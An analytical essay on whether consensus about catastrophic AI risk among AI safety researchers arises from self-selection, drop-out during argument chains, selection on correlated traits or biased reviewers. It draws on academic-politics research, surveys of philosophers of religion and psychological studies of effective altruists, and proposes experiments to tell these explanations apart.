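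Conservatives who stay in academia often keep their views to themselves. Jennings's *International Students & Conservative Students* describes a 2025 survey of past and current philosophy PhD students, 58 of them conservative. The conservatives were more satisfied than the others (4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.0), and being conservative had no statistically significant effect on employment. Of the 39 who wrote about how their politics had affected them, 31% described censoring themselves. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who never started a doctorate. The self-censorship also suggests that willingness to discriminate may do less damage than one would expect, because a committee can't act on an opinion that the candidate hides.

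### A closer parallel in philosophy of religion

Philosophy of religion is more like AI safety than most academic subjects are, because belief in God bears directly on its questions, while party politics has little to do with most subjects. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 72% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all respondents from leading departments. Only 47 specialists answered, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

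The philosophers who know the arguments for God best mostly believe in God. Taken as expert testimony, this suggests that perhaps the arguments are better than other philosophers realise. Or believers may be keener to spend their lives on the subject. For self-selection to explain the whole difference, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose this specialism. That ratio is large but not far-fetched, since most atheist philosophers think the question is closed and would rather work on something else.

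Knowing whether belief came before specialisation helps to decide between these readings. The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they had come to the field, and many had been religious first and took it up to understand their faith better. Some moved toward or away from theism after specialising. The theism of those who believed all along is weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are to someone without a prior commitment. The changes of mind are better evidence, though they could have had causes other than the arguments.

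Employers' preferences also affect who chooses to enter a field. Some religious colleges want staff who share their faith, and one of Jennings's respondents described a growing niche market for conservative and Christian academics. A theist might therefore choose philosophy of religion partly because it leads to jobs where theism helps. That person would be responding to screening they have not yet faced, which can happen without any employer rejecting an atheist.

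Agreement among AI safety researchers can be read in the same two ways, and showing that organisers and employers are unbiased would not settle which reading is correct. A field of people who were already worried when they entered would agree about the danger even if every organiser and employer had treated applicants fairly.

### What reputation would mean in AI safety

Gross's model applies only to people who have heard of the field, because a field's reputation can't attract or deter anyone else. Almost everyone knows roughly what a professor is, but many capable programmers couldn't name a single AI safety organisation.

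People who have heard of AI safety have different impressions of it. Someone who knows it from a book about extinction sees it as the field for people who think AI could kill everyone. That reputation would put off people with very low risk estimates, and perhaps some with modest ones who don't expect to fit in. Others see it as an offshoot of effective altruism, which could repel people who dislike the movement, including some who put the risk at 50%. A computer science student at Harvard may know it mainly as a popular research topic that offers stipends and looks good on a CV. If that last reputation is spreading, self-selection on risk estimates should be getting weaker, which would fit Lermen's complaint about fellows who had apparently never thought about extinction.

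He was trying to use reputation deliberately when he proposed a blunt warning on MATS's website. The warning would bring in more people who agreed, without anyone having to test for agreement.

Students who choose a career for the sake of a cause may be an even better comparison than future professors. *Self-Selecting into Polarization*, a conference paper from April 2026, covers first-year students, before party officials have had a chance to select them. It reports that those who intend to go into politics are already more ideologically extreme and more politically active than their peers.

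A field's reputation can also be wrong. The psychologists Inbar and Lammers surveyed thought their colleagues were more liberal on economics and foreign policy than those colleagues said they were. Conservatives kept quiet, so the field looked more uniform than it was. Something similar could happen in AI safety if the most alarmed people write the best-known books and give the most interviews. A student who puts the risk at 5% might then stay away from the field, even though many people in it would agree with her. Each student who stayed away for this reason would make the reputation more accurate.

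Critics may contribute to this self-selection. Matthew Woessner, a conservative, argues in the AAUP's *Rethinking the Plight of Conservatives in Higher Education* that campaigners who exaggerate the mistreatment of conservatives may be discouraging them from academic careers. People who call AI safety a cult and accuse it of lacking sceptics could likewise be discouraging sceptics from joining.

### Where the comparison fails

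A conservative chemist and a liberal chemist can run the same experiment for the same reasons, but beliefs about AI risk affect whether someone has a reason to work on AI safety. Some sorting by belief is therefore normal in the field, just as few people who think vaccines are useless train as immunologists. If people who put the risk from AI at 2% are scarcer there than people who put it at 40%, that needs explaining, because both groups have a reason to join.

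Inbar and Lammers argue that geologists don't have to accept colleagues who believe the earth is flat, because that belief is false, whereas a belief about abortion or inequality often can't be true or false in the same way. Risk estimates are in between. AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and some estimates are better supported than others, but nobody can yet check them as one can check the shape of the earth. A mentor who treats a 1% estimate as a plain error, or a sceptic who treats a 50% estimate as one, is claiming more certainty than the subject allows.

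This also makes bias harder to identify. Fosse, Gross and Ma conceded in a footnote that conservative scholars may get poor reviews because they reject the assumptions behind most research in their field, and that it isn't clear whether to call this political discrimination or ordinary scholarly judgement. That problem affects a few topics in most of academia, but in AI safety it could come up with almost any sceptical applicant, because a mentor who thinks a proposal underrates the danger may sincerely consider it weak.

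Employers in AI safety can also ask applicants openly about their beliefs. A professor elsewhere in the Wisconsin system told The College Fix that hiring on political grounds breaks university policy and the US Constitution. Universities have come closest to asking openly with diversity statements, in which applicants describe their commitment to diversity and inclusion. Critics call these statements a political litmus test, and by March 2025 ten states had restricted their use, according to the Manhattan Institute. Few people would object to a fellowship asking applicants why they want to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, because the question is relevant to the work.

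A conservative philosopher can write a dissertation on Aristotle without revealing his politics, but a sceptic applying to an AI safety programme has to explain why the danger is worth several months of her time. Gatekeepers therefore have more opportunity to select on belief than a university department does. BlueDot's acceptance rates for LessWrong readers and for people who clicked on LinkedIn advertisements are very different, which is at least consistent with such selection. Even if self-selection explains most of the politics of professors, we can't assume it explains as much of the risk estimates in AI safety.

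The two cases also differ in timing. Many young people get their politics from their families and have settled views before they choose a career, but hardly anyone grows up with an estimate of AI risk. Ruth, the student who saw a poster after reading one article, might have had no number in mind when she decided to go to the talk, and formed one only after several weeks of reading. If people like her already differed from the students who walked past, it must have been in something other than a considered estimate, perhaps in how much they enjoy abstract arguments or how readily they worry about strangers.

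## Why a filter for openness can still select on conclusions

Suppose Ruth and the students who walked past the poster differ only in how willing they are to follow an unfamiliar argument. A programme that looks for people like her can still end up with people whose average risk estimate is much higher than that of its applicants. This can happen even if the organisers are honest, care how applicants think and not what they conclude, and never ask for a risk estimate. Doubters may leave partway through a long argument, open people may happen to be more worried than others, or reviewers may mistake agreement for openness.

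### Leaving partway through the argument

Trammell's model of repeated drop-out comes from an essay that Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, reposted on LessWrong. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hears a first round of arguments for it. How strong those arguments seem depends partly on luck:

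perceived strength = true strength + random error

The error averages zero, so listeners as a group are neither gullible nor stubborn. Anyone who finds the first round of arguments too weak stops there. The others state their remaining objections, hear a second round in reply and decide again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the advanced arguments believe the claim, because only people whom the early arguments happened to persuade went on to hear them. Trammell thinks most people chosen at random would remain unconvinced if they had to listen to every argument.

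Suppose the case for catastrophic risk has five steps, and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it, regardless of what they thought of the others.

| Step | Hear it | Reject it and leave | Accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |

Two-thirds of the 1,000 listeners have left, each after rejecting a step that most people accept. No organiser turned anyone away. Of the 410 who heard the whole case, 80% believe it, but if all 1,000 had stayed to the end, only 33% would have accepted every step. If believers put the risk at 30% and everyone else puts it at 3%, the average estimate is about 12% among the original 1,000 and 30% among those who remain.

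The believers are also likely to feel more certain than they should. Each sceptic's reason for doubt will look to them like an odd mistake that nearly everyone who knows the reply can spot, and other sceptics will often agree. For example, 128 people left over step three, but 512 accepted it, and 184 of those 512 later rejected another step.

An organiser could sincerely see a group like this as a filter for openness, since the people who remain were willing to keep listening. A student who left after step two looks closed-minded by comparison, but she may have considered that step as fairly as anyone.

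The size of the effect depends on whether the same people reject each step. If the 200 people who reject step one are the only ones who would reject any later step, 800 believers remain instead of 328. A case for AI risk may also not need every step. Someone who thinks there are several separate routes to catastrophe can reject one and keep a high estimate, so the model fits best where a course presents the case as a single chain. Real groups also lose people for other reasons, such as coursework.

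Drop-out has a stronger selection effect when arguments are vague. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* expresses the worry that effective altruists don't appreciate how qualitative the arguments for extinction risk are, or how dangerous that is when combined with selection. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are among its examples. In Trammell's terms, a qualitative argument leaves room for large errors in perceived strength. If there were no such errors and everyone had the same standard, everyone would accept or reject each step together, and the people who stayed would be no different from the people who left.

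Charlie Steiner, one of two people who suggested changes to the model online, thought that people might sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject rather than with one step. He didn't expect this to change the result much. That seems right for the beliefs of the people who remain, but in his version someone who has left may not be able to say which argument put her off.

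The writer 1a3orn argued that a bad early step can protect later ones from criticism. Suppose only 20% of listeners accept the first step, and the other steps are as before. Then 128 people hear step four instead of 512. If one listener in a hundred could spot a serious flaw in that step, about five would do so in the original version, but only about one with the bad first step. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a leader who is rude to critics could have the same effect.

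### When open people are also more worried

Now suppose nobody drops out, and a programme measures openness and admits the people with the highest scores. If applicants who are more open also tend to have higher risk estimates, the people admitted will be more worried, on average, than the applicants as a whole.

Personnel psychologists have a formula for how far choosing people on one trait shifts another. Applied to risk estimates, it is:

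shift in mean log-odds = r × SD × φ(z) / q

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −2.94 for 5% and 0 for 50%. They suit risk estimates because these range from well below 1% to above 90%, and adding a fixed amount to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The other symbols are:

- r is the correlation, among applicants, between openness scores and the log-odds they give to catastrophe.
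- SD is the standard deviation of applicants' log-odds, which measures how much they disagree.
- q is the share of applicants the programme admits.
- z is the cutoff score that admits exactly that share, in standard deviations above the average openness score.
- φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that cutoff.

If openness scores follow a bell curve, φ(z)/q is the average score of the people admitted, in standard deviations above the overall average. Multiplying by r gives how much of that difference carries over to their risk estimates. *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* tabulates the same quantity for employers who want to know how much better their recruits will perform if they hire on a test.

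For example, if r = 0.3, SD = 1.5, q = 5% and the applicants' median estimate is 5%, the cutoff is z = 1.645. The curve has a height of 0.103 there, so the people admitted average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in openness. The shift is 0.3 × 1.5 × 2.06 = 0.93, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and raises the median estimate to about 12% among those admitted. The mean is higher than the median because a few very high estimates pull it up, and it rises from about 10% among applicants to about 18% among those admitted.

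The next table gives the centre of the admitted group for other invented values, keeping the same median and spread.

| Correlation (r) | Admit 50% | Admit 20% | Admit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 13% | 20% |

If r is zero, selection doesn't shift risk estimates, however strict the programme is. Otherwise, the size of the shift depends on the share admitted as well as the correlation. *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs* (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989) reports that the psychologist Hubert Brogden made this point about the benefits of testing in 1949 and thought people had paid too little attention to it. The point applies equally to side effects. Kidd cited the fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3% as a sign of rising standards. At those two rates, φ(z)/q is 1.10 and 2.13. So if MATS had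 chosen fellows on any one trait with a constant correlation with risk estimates, the shift would have almost doubled without a change in the criteria or the applicants.

Real programmes measure openness badly, which weakens the effect. If readers' scores correlate at 0.5 with actual openness, and their mistakes are unrelated to applicants' beliefs, the correlation between scores and beliefs is 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the admitted group centres near 8%.

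Using several criteria can strengthen the effect again. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* gives a formula for the correlation between an outcome and a weighted total of several scores. Suppose a programme adds up applicants' scores for altruism, drive, curiosity and openness, and each score has a correlation of just 0.15 with the log-odds of their risk estimates. If the four scores are uncorrelated with each other, their total has a correlation of 0.3 with those log-odds. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3, the total's correlation is 0.22. An organiser could therefore check each criterion separately, find only a weak correlation with risk estimates, and still admit an unusually worried group.

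Even so, this mechanism can't easily produce a very large gap. With the same spread and a 5% admission rate, moving the centre from 2% to 20% would take a correlation of about 0.8, which would be extraordinarily high for a personality trait and a belief. With a weaker correlation, a gap that large would require estimates to vary much more among applicants, or some other factor to contribute.

The correlation could also be negative. Among people who arrived already alarmed, the most open might be the most willing to doubt. If r were −0.3, the admitted group in the example would centre near 2%. Psychologists have some evidence on how open-mindedness relates to interest in these causes, but the relationship could easily differ between a LessWrong meetup and a computer science department.

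Something like this may have happened at MATS in summer 2026. The skills composite did not include how closely applicants' rankings of AI risks matched the reference ordering, but MATS reports a correlation of 0.14 between that match and whether mentors ranked the applicant. Based on its figures for each fifth of the pool, the average match was about 69 out of 100 among all applicants and about 77 among those mentors ranked. Skill may not have been the only cause, because applicants also described their motivation before the first screen. The change in fellows' actual risk estimates could have been larger, smaller or zero.

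### When reviewers mistake agreement for openness

A programme that selects for openness could still select on belief if reviewers misjudge who is open, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 equally open applicants, 300 find the case for catastrophic risk persuasive. A first reviewer rates 80% of the persuaded as open but only 40% of the rest. That leaves 240 persuaded and 280 unpersuaded applicants, so the persuaded share rises from 30% to 46%. If a second reviewer has the same bias and judges independently, 192 and 112 remain, and the share rises to 63%. If the persuaded put the risk at 30% on average and the others at 3%, the two reviews raise the group's average estimate from about 11% to 20%.

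Only the ratio of the two pass rates affects the mix. A programme that passed 10% of the persuaded and 5% of the rest would end up with the same mix as one that passed 80% and 40%. A small bias can also compound over several reviews. With pass rates of 60% and 50% at each review, the persuaded would be a minority after one review but 52% of the group after five.

In the original example, more than a third of the people admitted after two reviews are unpersuaded. Organisers might take this as proof that they welcome doubters, even though they rejected 588 of the 700 doubters who applied.

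A reviewer could select on conclusions without meaning to. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites studies in which philosophers of religion who believe in God responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. If people trained to judge arguments do this, a volunteer hurrying through forty applications probably does too. To a reviewer who thinks the risk from AI is high, an applicant whose essay puts it at 1% may seem to have missed something, even if an equally good essay that puts it at 40% seems thoughtful.

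Some application questions make it easy to mistake having changed one's mind for being open-minded. Applicants to Yale's fellowship had to describe something they had recently changed their minds about. If an AI safety program asked this, someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 20% after reading the arguments would have an ideal answer. Someone who read them just as carefully and stayed at 1% would have no change to describe, though she might have had to resist more social pressure.

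Yale's organisers also wrote one version of the bias into the basic standard that replaced their rankings. According to *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, applicants met it if they finished the application, came to the interview, could commit the time and "didn’t say things that seem to directly contrast with EA". The organisers thought such statements suggested that an applicant would definitely not be receptive. One organiser explained that someone disruptive and extremely hostile to the ideas could spoil the discussions for others. That is a good reason to exclude disruptive people, but a polite student who rejects a central claim of effective altruism might improve the discussion.

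The same organisers were testing checkboxes in place of subjective scores, partly to reduce unconscious bias, and admitted that the checkboxes could also be biased. If one checkbox were for receptiveness, reviewers might agree more often but still exclude the same doubters.

### Why agreement doesn't prove that the filter is at fault

The same arithmetic would apply if the claim were true. Nearly everyone who completes a geology degree thinks the earth is billions of years old, and people who reject that idea are probably less likely to enrol. Few people conclude from this that geologists have fooled themselves. If the arguments for catastrophic AI risk are sound, fair-minded people who study them should come to agree, and a programme that selected well for openness would end up with worried people even if it did nothing wrong.

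The philosopher Edward Feser (2009) made the strongest form of this defence when writing about philosophy of religion, where most specialists believe in God. He concluded that most academic philosophers are more confident in atheism than they have reason to be. He also cited Quentin Smith, an atheist who thought most of his fellow naturalists (philosophers who think nothing supernatural exists) had no justification for their view. A defender of AI safety could say much the same about computer scientists who dismiss extinction risk after reading one newspaper article.

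Critics attribute the specialists' agreement to self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias (exapologist, 2012, *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*), but this alternative explanation doesn't refute Feser.

When many doubters drop out of a course, agreement among those who finish is weak evidence for the course's arguments, but it isn't evidence against them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of finishers agree with the arguments if they are sound, and 80% agree if they are unsound, because doubters have left. An outsider who thinks the arguments are 50% likely to be sound should move to 53% after learning that a randomly chosen finisher agrees. If nobody had left and only 20% of finishers would agree with unsound arguments, the outsider should move to 82%.

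The defence works better for some mechanisms than others. If the arguments are sound, the people who drop out are mostly those whose random errors led them away from the right answer, so losing them makes the group more accurate. A correlation between openness and high estimates is also what one would expect if open people judge the evidence better. Reviewers who prefer the persuaded among equally open applicants are harder to defend. Their preference would make the intake more accurate if the case were sound, but it would fill a programme with people who share the reviewers' views whether or not those views were right.

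In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon offered a different defence. For some time, Raemon didn't fully accept the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and clever people might have been able to make it convincing even if it was false. Raemon's mind changed over about four years, partly because of reading critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who didn't seem to understand or address the main points. More recently, Raemon had seen critics address most of the real points. Some suggested different ways to approach the problem, but none made the risk seem small.

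Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies from critics are some evidence for the arguments, but thought that selection is so strong and so hard to remove that one can learn only a limited amount from them. Trammell's model supports that caution. A person who leaves over step two never hears step five, so any criticism she writes will seem to miss the main points, even if step five is wrong. That explanation is less convincing for a critic who has argued about AI for many years. The quality of objections from people who have heard the entire case and still reject it would be better evidence. In the five-step example, only 82 of 1,000 listeners are in that group, and they have little reason to write their objections down.

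### If some people judge the arguments much better than others

A weakness of Trammell's comparison with randomly chosen listeners is that most people who sat through the case for general relativity wouldn't be able to judge it, so their doubts would be weak evidence about physics. Noosphere89 argues that when ability is very unequal and a few people contribute far more than the rest, an outsider may be unable to tell a small group that has understood something from one that selection has misled. Both are insular and confident, and both think their critics don't understand.

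Noosphere89 quotes an interview in which the speaker says that the ability to make discoveries early and with little evidence is unusually rare in pure mathematics and theoretical physics. Experiment and engineering matter more in machine learning, so the link between results and raw ability is probably weaker there. This limits how far people in AI safety can use the argument. It would be surprising if only a tiny minority of competent machine learning researchers could follow a sound case about the systems they build, although parts of the case concern future systems and draw on other subjects.

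In Trammell's model, good judges should be unusually common among the people who stay if the case is sound, and among those who leave if it isn't. If careful listeners make random errors half as large as other people's, about 95% of them would accept a sound step that 80% of ordinary listeners accept. Over five such steps, 79% of the careful listeners would remain, compared with 33% of the others. But if a step falls as far short of what listeners should accept as the sound step was above it, 20% of ordinary listeners would accept it and only about 5% of careful ones would.

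Researchers would need to measure judgement without looking at what people conclude about AI risk. A coding test measures the wrong skill. It would be better to use people's forecasting records on other subjects, or to test how well they find flaws in arguments about, say, monetary policy. Researchers would also need to make sure that everyone had heard a competent version of the case for AI risk.

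### Observations that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test is to choose at random who hears the arguments. Researchers could recruit people who had not chosen the subject, assign half of them by lottery to hear the full case and the best objections, and pay them to stay to the end. If those who heard the arguments finished with estimates close to those of people in AI safety, drop-out would no longer be needed to explain the field's views. In the five-step example, 80% of volunteers who heard everything believed the case, while 33% of a random group would. A gap that large would be obvious with 50 people in each group. The researchers would have to count everyone they had assigned, including those who stopped listening, or drop-out would bias the experiment too.

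The result would depend heavily on what people heard. In a casual survey of the American public, AI Impacts found that adding counterarguments reversed the effect of arguments for AI risk. Random exposure also measures whether an argument persuades people, and bad arguments can be persuasive. Even so, a case that convinced only people who had chosen to hear it would deserve less confidence than one that convinced skilled people who had not chosen to hear it.

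Selective programmes can use lotteries too. *Randomization's capacity for flexibility*, from J-PAL, a network for randomised evaluations, describes a design that J-PAL researchers drew up with Pursuit, which trains low-income New Yorkers as software engineers. Applicants would give consent at the start and go through the usual screening, online assessments, workshop, team exercise and interview. A lottery would then give two-thirds of those who qualified a place and put the rest in a comparison group. Pursuit planned to recruit more applicants to fill both groups without lowering its standards.

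MATS or BlueDot Impact could copy this, but it would only show what the programme does to people who have already passed the filter. To learn about the filter itself, they would have to admit some applicants they would normally reject. Pursuit could have relaxed its criteria at the end of the process to learn whether its threshold was useful, but it preferred to keep a high bar. One commenter on Yale's results suggested choosing fellows at random from across the whole range of scores. Yale partly did this in autumn 2020, when it admitted everyone it interviewed.

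Following up people who leave would be an easier way to test the drop-out model. People may not reply once they have left, so organisers would ask everyone in the first session, and again each week, for a risk estimate and any argument they found unconvincing. If leavers and stayers have similar estimates just before the leavers go, drop-out isn't selecting on conclusions. If the leavers' estimates are much lower, it probably is, and researchers could then send them the replies they had missed. If the case is sound, most people who left because they hadn't heard a good answer should be persuaded. If it's a chain of weak steps, many would accept the reply and then object to the next step. Asking for an overall estimate as well as specific objections would also identify the people Steiner had in mind, who got tired of the whole subject.

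Researchers could use blind grading to test for biased judging. They could write pairs of essays that weigh the same considerations with the same care, one ending with a risk estimate of 2% and the other with 40%, and give each reviewer one essay from each pair at random. If reviewers called the 40% essays "open" twice as often, as in the earlier example, a few dozen reviewers would be enough to show it. Tahk used much the same method when he varied the opinions of an imaginary job applicant at Wisconsin. The researchers should also ask reviewers for their own risk estimates, since sceptics may be biased in the opposite direction.

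If persuaded applicants still scored higher when reviewers couldn't see their conclusions, the reviewers' reaction to those conclusions would not explain the gap. Persuaded applicants might be more open, or they might have learned to write in the style reviewers like. But conclusions are hard to hide in real applications, because an essay that gives four reasons for doubt is recognisable as a sceptic's even without its last line. A programme could instead have a worried reviewer and a sceptical one grade each application, and look closely at the cases where they disagree.

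MATS could run part of this test almost for free with the language model that graded its summer 2026 applications. Staff could take a few hundred old applications, add a sentence to each that puts the risk at 2% in one version and 40% in another, and compare the model's scores. Mentors might have a bias that the model lacks, and testing for it would require them to read the essays themselves.

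## Psychological traits that draw people to effective altruism and to concern about extinction

Choosing people for openness can raise the average risk estimate if open people are already more worried, but psychologists have hardly ever measured whether they are. They have studied who likes effective altruism (EA) on first hearing of it, who is afraid of AI, and how bad people think human extinction would be. None of these attitudes implies a high risk estimate. An enthusiastic supporter of EA may devote her career to malaria, and someone who is very afraid of AI may put the chance of extinction at 1%.

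### Two scales for interest in effective altruism

The psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues wanted to know why effective altruism immediately appeals to some people and not others. They wrote a long list of moral statements and dropped the ones that didn't predict interest in the movement. They then used factor analysis to group statements whose ratings tended to rise and fall together, which produced two scales of six statements each. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

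The first scale, "expansive altruism", measures willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, including strangers far away. High scorers agree that they would change career if it improved the lives of people in need, and that suffering matters about equally whatever the species. The second, "effectiveness-focus", measures willingness to do the most good even when the choice is uncomfortable. High scorers on this scale agree that "helping one person is less valuable than helping two people to the same extent", and that one should usually help the larger group even if it seems unfair.

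Americans recruited online averaged 4.4 on both scales, and the two scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.23). Many people are generous but dislike comparing good causes, or are happy to compare them but wouldn't give up much for any of them.

The researchers also gave 259 of these Americans a short summary of effective altruism. Agreement with it correlated more strongly with effectiveness-focus (0.49) than with expansive altruism (0.32). But expansive altruism was more strongly correlated with wanting to learn more (0.47, against 0.21 for effectiveness-focus) and with being open to changing career (0.49 against 0.19). People who focus on effectiveness may agree with the ideas without acting on them, whereas reading groups and fellowships depend on people who will act. Expansive altruism may therefore matter more for recruitment than the figures for agreement suggest.

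The method inflates some of these correlations. One reader with a background in measurement objected that the researchers had kept statements because they predicted interest in effective altruism, so the finished scales were bound to predict it. The statement about changing career is also nearly the same as the later question on that topic. But the scales still predicted agreement fairly well among 96 students at New York University, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.35.

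About 14% of the American sample scored 5 or more on both scales, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists the researchers recruited through social media. Part of that difference may have developed after people joined. One commenter agreed with many of the statements but doubted they would have before getting involved, and the researchers accepted that involvement plausibly raises scores. The commenter suggested testing newcomers when they start an introductory course and again a year later, which would show how much their scores rise.

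Values like these can't be enough to bring people into effective altruism. If 14% of American adults held them, that would be more than 35 million people, and hardly any of them are effective altruists. The researchers thought 6%, the figure among the NYU students, was closer to the share who might become highly engaged, but probably still too high, because it is easy to say on a survey that you would change career. They also warned against using the scales to select people for fellowships, since applicants could work out the best answers and scrupulous ones might rate themselves too low.

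A teaching assistant at Stanford gave the scales to 27 first-year students taking a class called "Preventing Human Extinction" in 2022. They averaged 4.2 and 4.3, no higher than the online sample, and only one scored above 5 on both scales. With so few students this could be chance, and some may have chosen the class because it fitted their timetable. Still, if unusual altruism made people curious about extinction, one would expect to find it in these students.

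Among the effective altruists, those who put existential risk or the far future first scored higher on expansive altruism (5.9 vs. 5.3) and effectiveness-focus (6.2 vs. 5.8) than those who put global poverty first. The first difference, unlike the second, is partly built into the scale, because one of its six statements is about giving great weight to the welfare of people living thousands of years in the future. If the first group rated that statement two points higher, that alone would account for more than half of the gap.

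Other measures of values give similar results. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. Both groups of altruists cared about a wider range of beings than the public did, and believed more strongly in helping whoever needs it most. The effective altruists were more willing than either other group to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many. They also attached less moral importance to deferring to authority. This is a little surprising because critics of the movement think newcomers defer too much, but someone can reject traditional authority and still trust the person who runs their reading group.

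All of this concerns interest in effective altruism, or membership of it. Neither team asked how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Open-minded thinking among NYU students

The NYU study also tested whether people who like effective altruism tend to weigh evidence fairly. The students completed a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own beliefs and changing one's mind when that evidence is good. Being open to the arguments about AI risk means something close to this. More than two-thirds of the students had never heard of effective altruism, and most of those who thought they had couldn't explain it, so the researchers could observe something like a first reaction.

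The table gives the correlation of each trait with the students' responses.

| Response | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus | Open-minded thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with effective altruism | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Wants to learn more | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Would sign up for a newsletter | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Would read a book about it | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Would consider giving 10% of income | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
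| Is open to changing career | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Open-minded thinking predicted only the last response. Values appear to determine who is attracted to effective altruism, and students who readily reconsider their beliefs seem hardly more likely to be interested than those who never do.

The sample is too small to support a conclusion that firm. With 96 people, a measured correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.29. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would have about an even chance of missing it at the usual standard of significance. The study would have needed nearly 800 students to detect a true correlation of 0.1 four times out of five. The results do make it unlikely that open-mindedness matters as much as expansive altruism for agreement or for willingness to donate.

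The students also differed less from each other in open-mindedness than in their values (a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with about 1.1), which makes any correlation harder to find. They all came from a business school's participant pool. People who consider themselves open-minded also may not be, especially about beliefs they care about.

The one clear exception, openness to changing career, complicates the simple reading because it is the response closest to what recruiters want. With six responses tested, one could stand out by chance, but a correlation of 0.30 is strong enough that chance is not the most likely explanation. Perhaps people who are willing to revise their beliefs are also willing to revise their plans, whether or not they like effective altruism.

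Caviola's group suggested that open-mindedness matters little at first contact and more later, when people have to compare causes. They cited early results from another project, in which members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, scored higher on open-minded thinking than Americans recruited online. This could be because values determine who first gets involved and openness helps determine who stays, or because the movement teaches its members to praise changing one's mind.

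Openness and values are also somewhat related. At NYU, open-minded thinking correlated with effectiveness-focus at 0.24. Other psychologists have found that intellectually curious people are more inclined to judge actions by their consequences. An organiser who looked only for curious, fair-minded students might therefore recruit more people than usual who think in terms of lives saved per dollar, and some of them would find the case for preventing extinction persuasive for that reason.

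A summary of effective altruism is also much easier to accept than the case for catastrophic AI risk. Most people already agree that charities should spend money well. Someone who hears that a machine might kill everyone has to suspend disbelief through several weeks of reading, so open-mindedness could matter far more in accepting that claim. Nobody seems to have repeated the NYU test with a text about AI risk and a question about its probability, although this would require only a few hundred students and an afternoon.

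### Temperament among effective altruists and alignment researchers

Temperament might explain who joins AI safety if neither openness nor values does. Perhaps the field attracts anxious people, who expect the worst of most things, or people who like strange ideas.

The largest dataset comes from the 2018 EA Survey, in which 1,602 people answered at least some optional questions about personality. The Big Five are the traits psychologists use most: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. Openness covers imagination and a liking for novelty, so someone can be very open without weighing arguments fairly.

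Effective altruists are younger than the general public and more often male, and personality varies with age and sex, so the analysts compared respondents with people of the same age and sex. They highlighted that younger men and older women were more conscientious than their peers, and that men were less neurotic. Among men in their twenties, the difference in neuroticism was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but contrary to the stereotype. Respondents also scored very high on *need for cognition*, the enjoyment of hard thinking. For every statement on that scale, the most common answer was the most extreme one.

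Several people had predicted that effective altruists would be unusually neurotic. One commenter thought they might be confusing a movement that makes its members anxious with one that attracts anxious people. Nervous people tend to avoid stressful jobs such as air-traffic control, and unstable grants and constant talk of doing better could also put them off effective altruism. The analysts said they couldn't tell whether calm people were more likely to join or anxious people more likely to leave, because that would have required measuring the same members over several years.

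Personality only weakly predicted which causes respondents favoured. After controls for age and sex, those who preferred long-term causes, including AI risk, scored slightly lower on empathic concern, on taking other people's perspective and on searching through every option before choosing. There was no such difference in any of the Big Five traits. An amateur analyst who examined the same survey separately had predicted that people who made AI safety their top priority would be higher in openness than people who wanted to give it nothing, but found no statistically significant difference.

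These null results are limited because the survey measured each Big Five trait with just two questions. It also included only people already in the movement, so it has the same range restriction as Yale's interview scores. A liking for abstract ideas could have drawn nearly all the respondents to the movement without predicting which cause they would choose.

AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 technical alignment researchers in 2024. It reported that both groups were *more* neurotic than the general population, and also more open, extraverted and conscientious. Its general-population sample appears to have been Brazilian. The EA Survey's analysts pointed this out and preferred norms split by age and sex, so their result on neuroticism deserves more trust, even though their data were six years older.

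AE Studio's two groups can be compared without relying on the Brazilians. Alignment researchers were less agreeable and less conscientious than the effective altruists, and slightly but not significantly more open. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition, but the alignment researchers cared more about liberty. The effective altruists in the sample did not do technical alignment work, so these differences suggest that AI safety draws a somewhat different type of person from the movement that supplied many of its early recruits.

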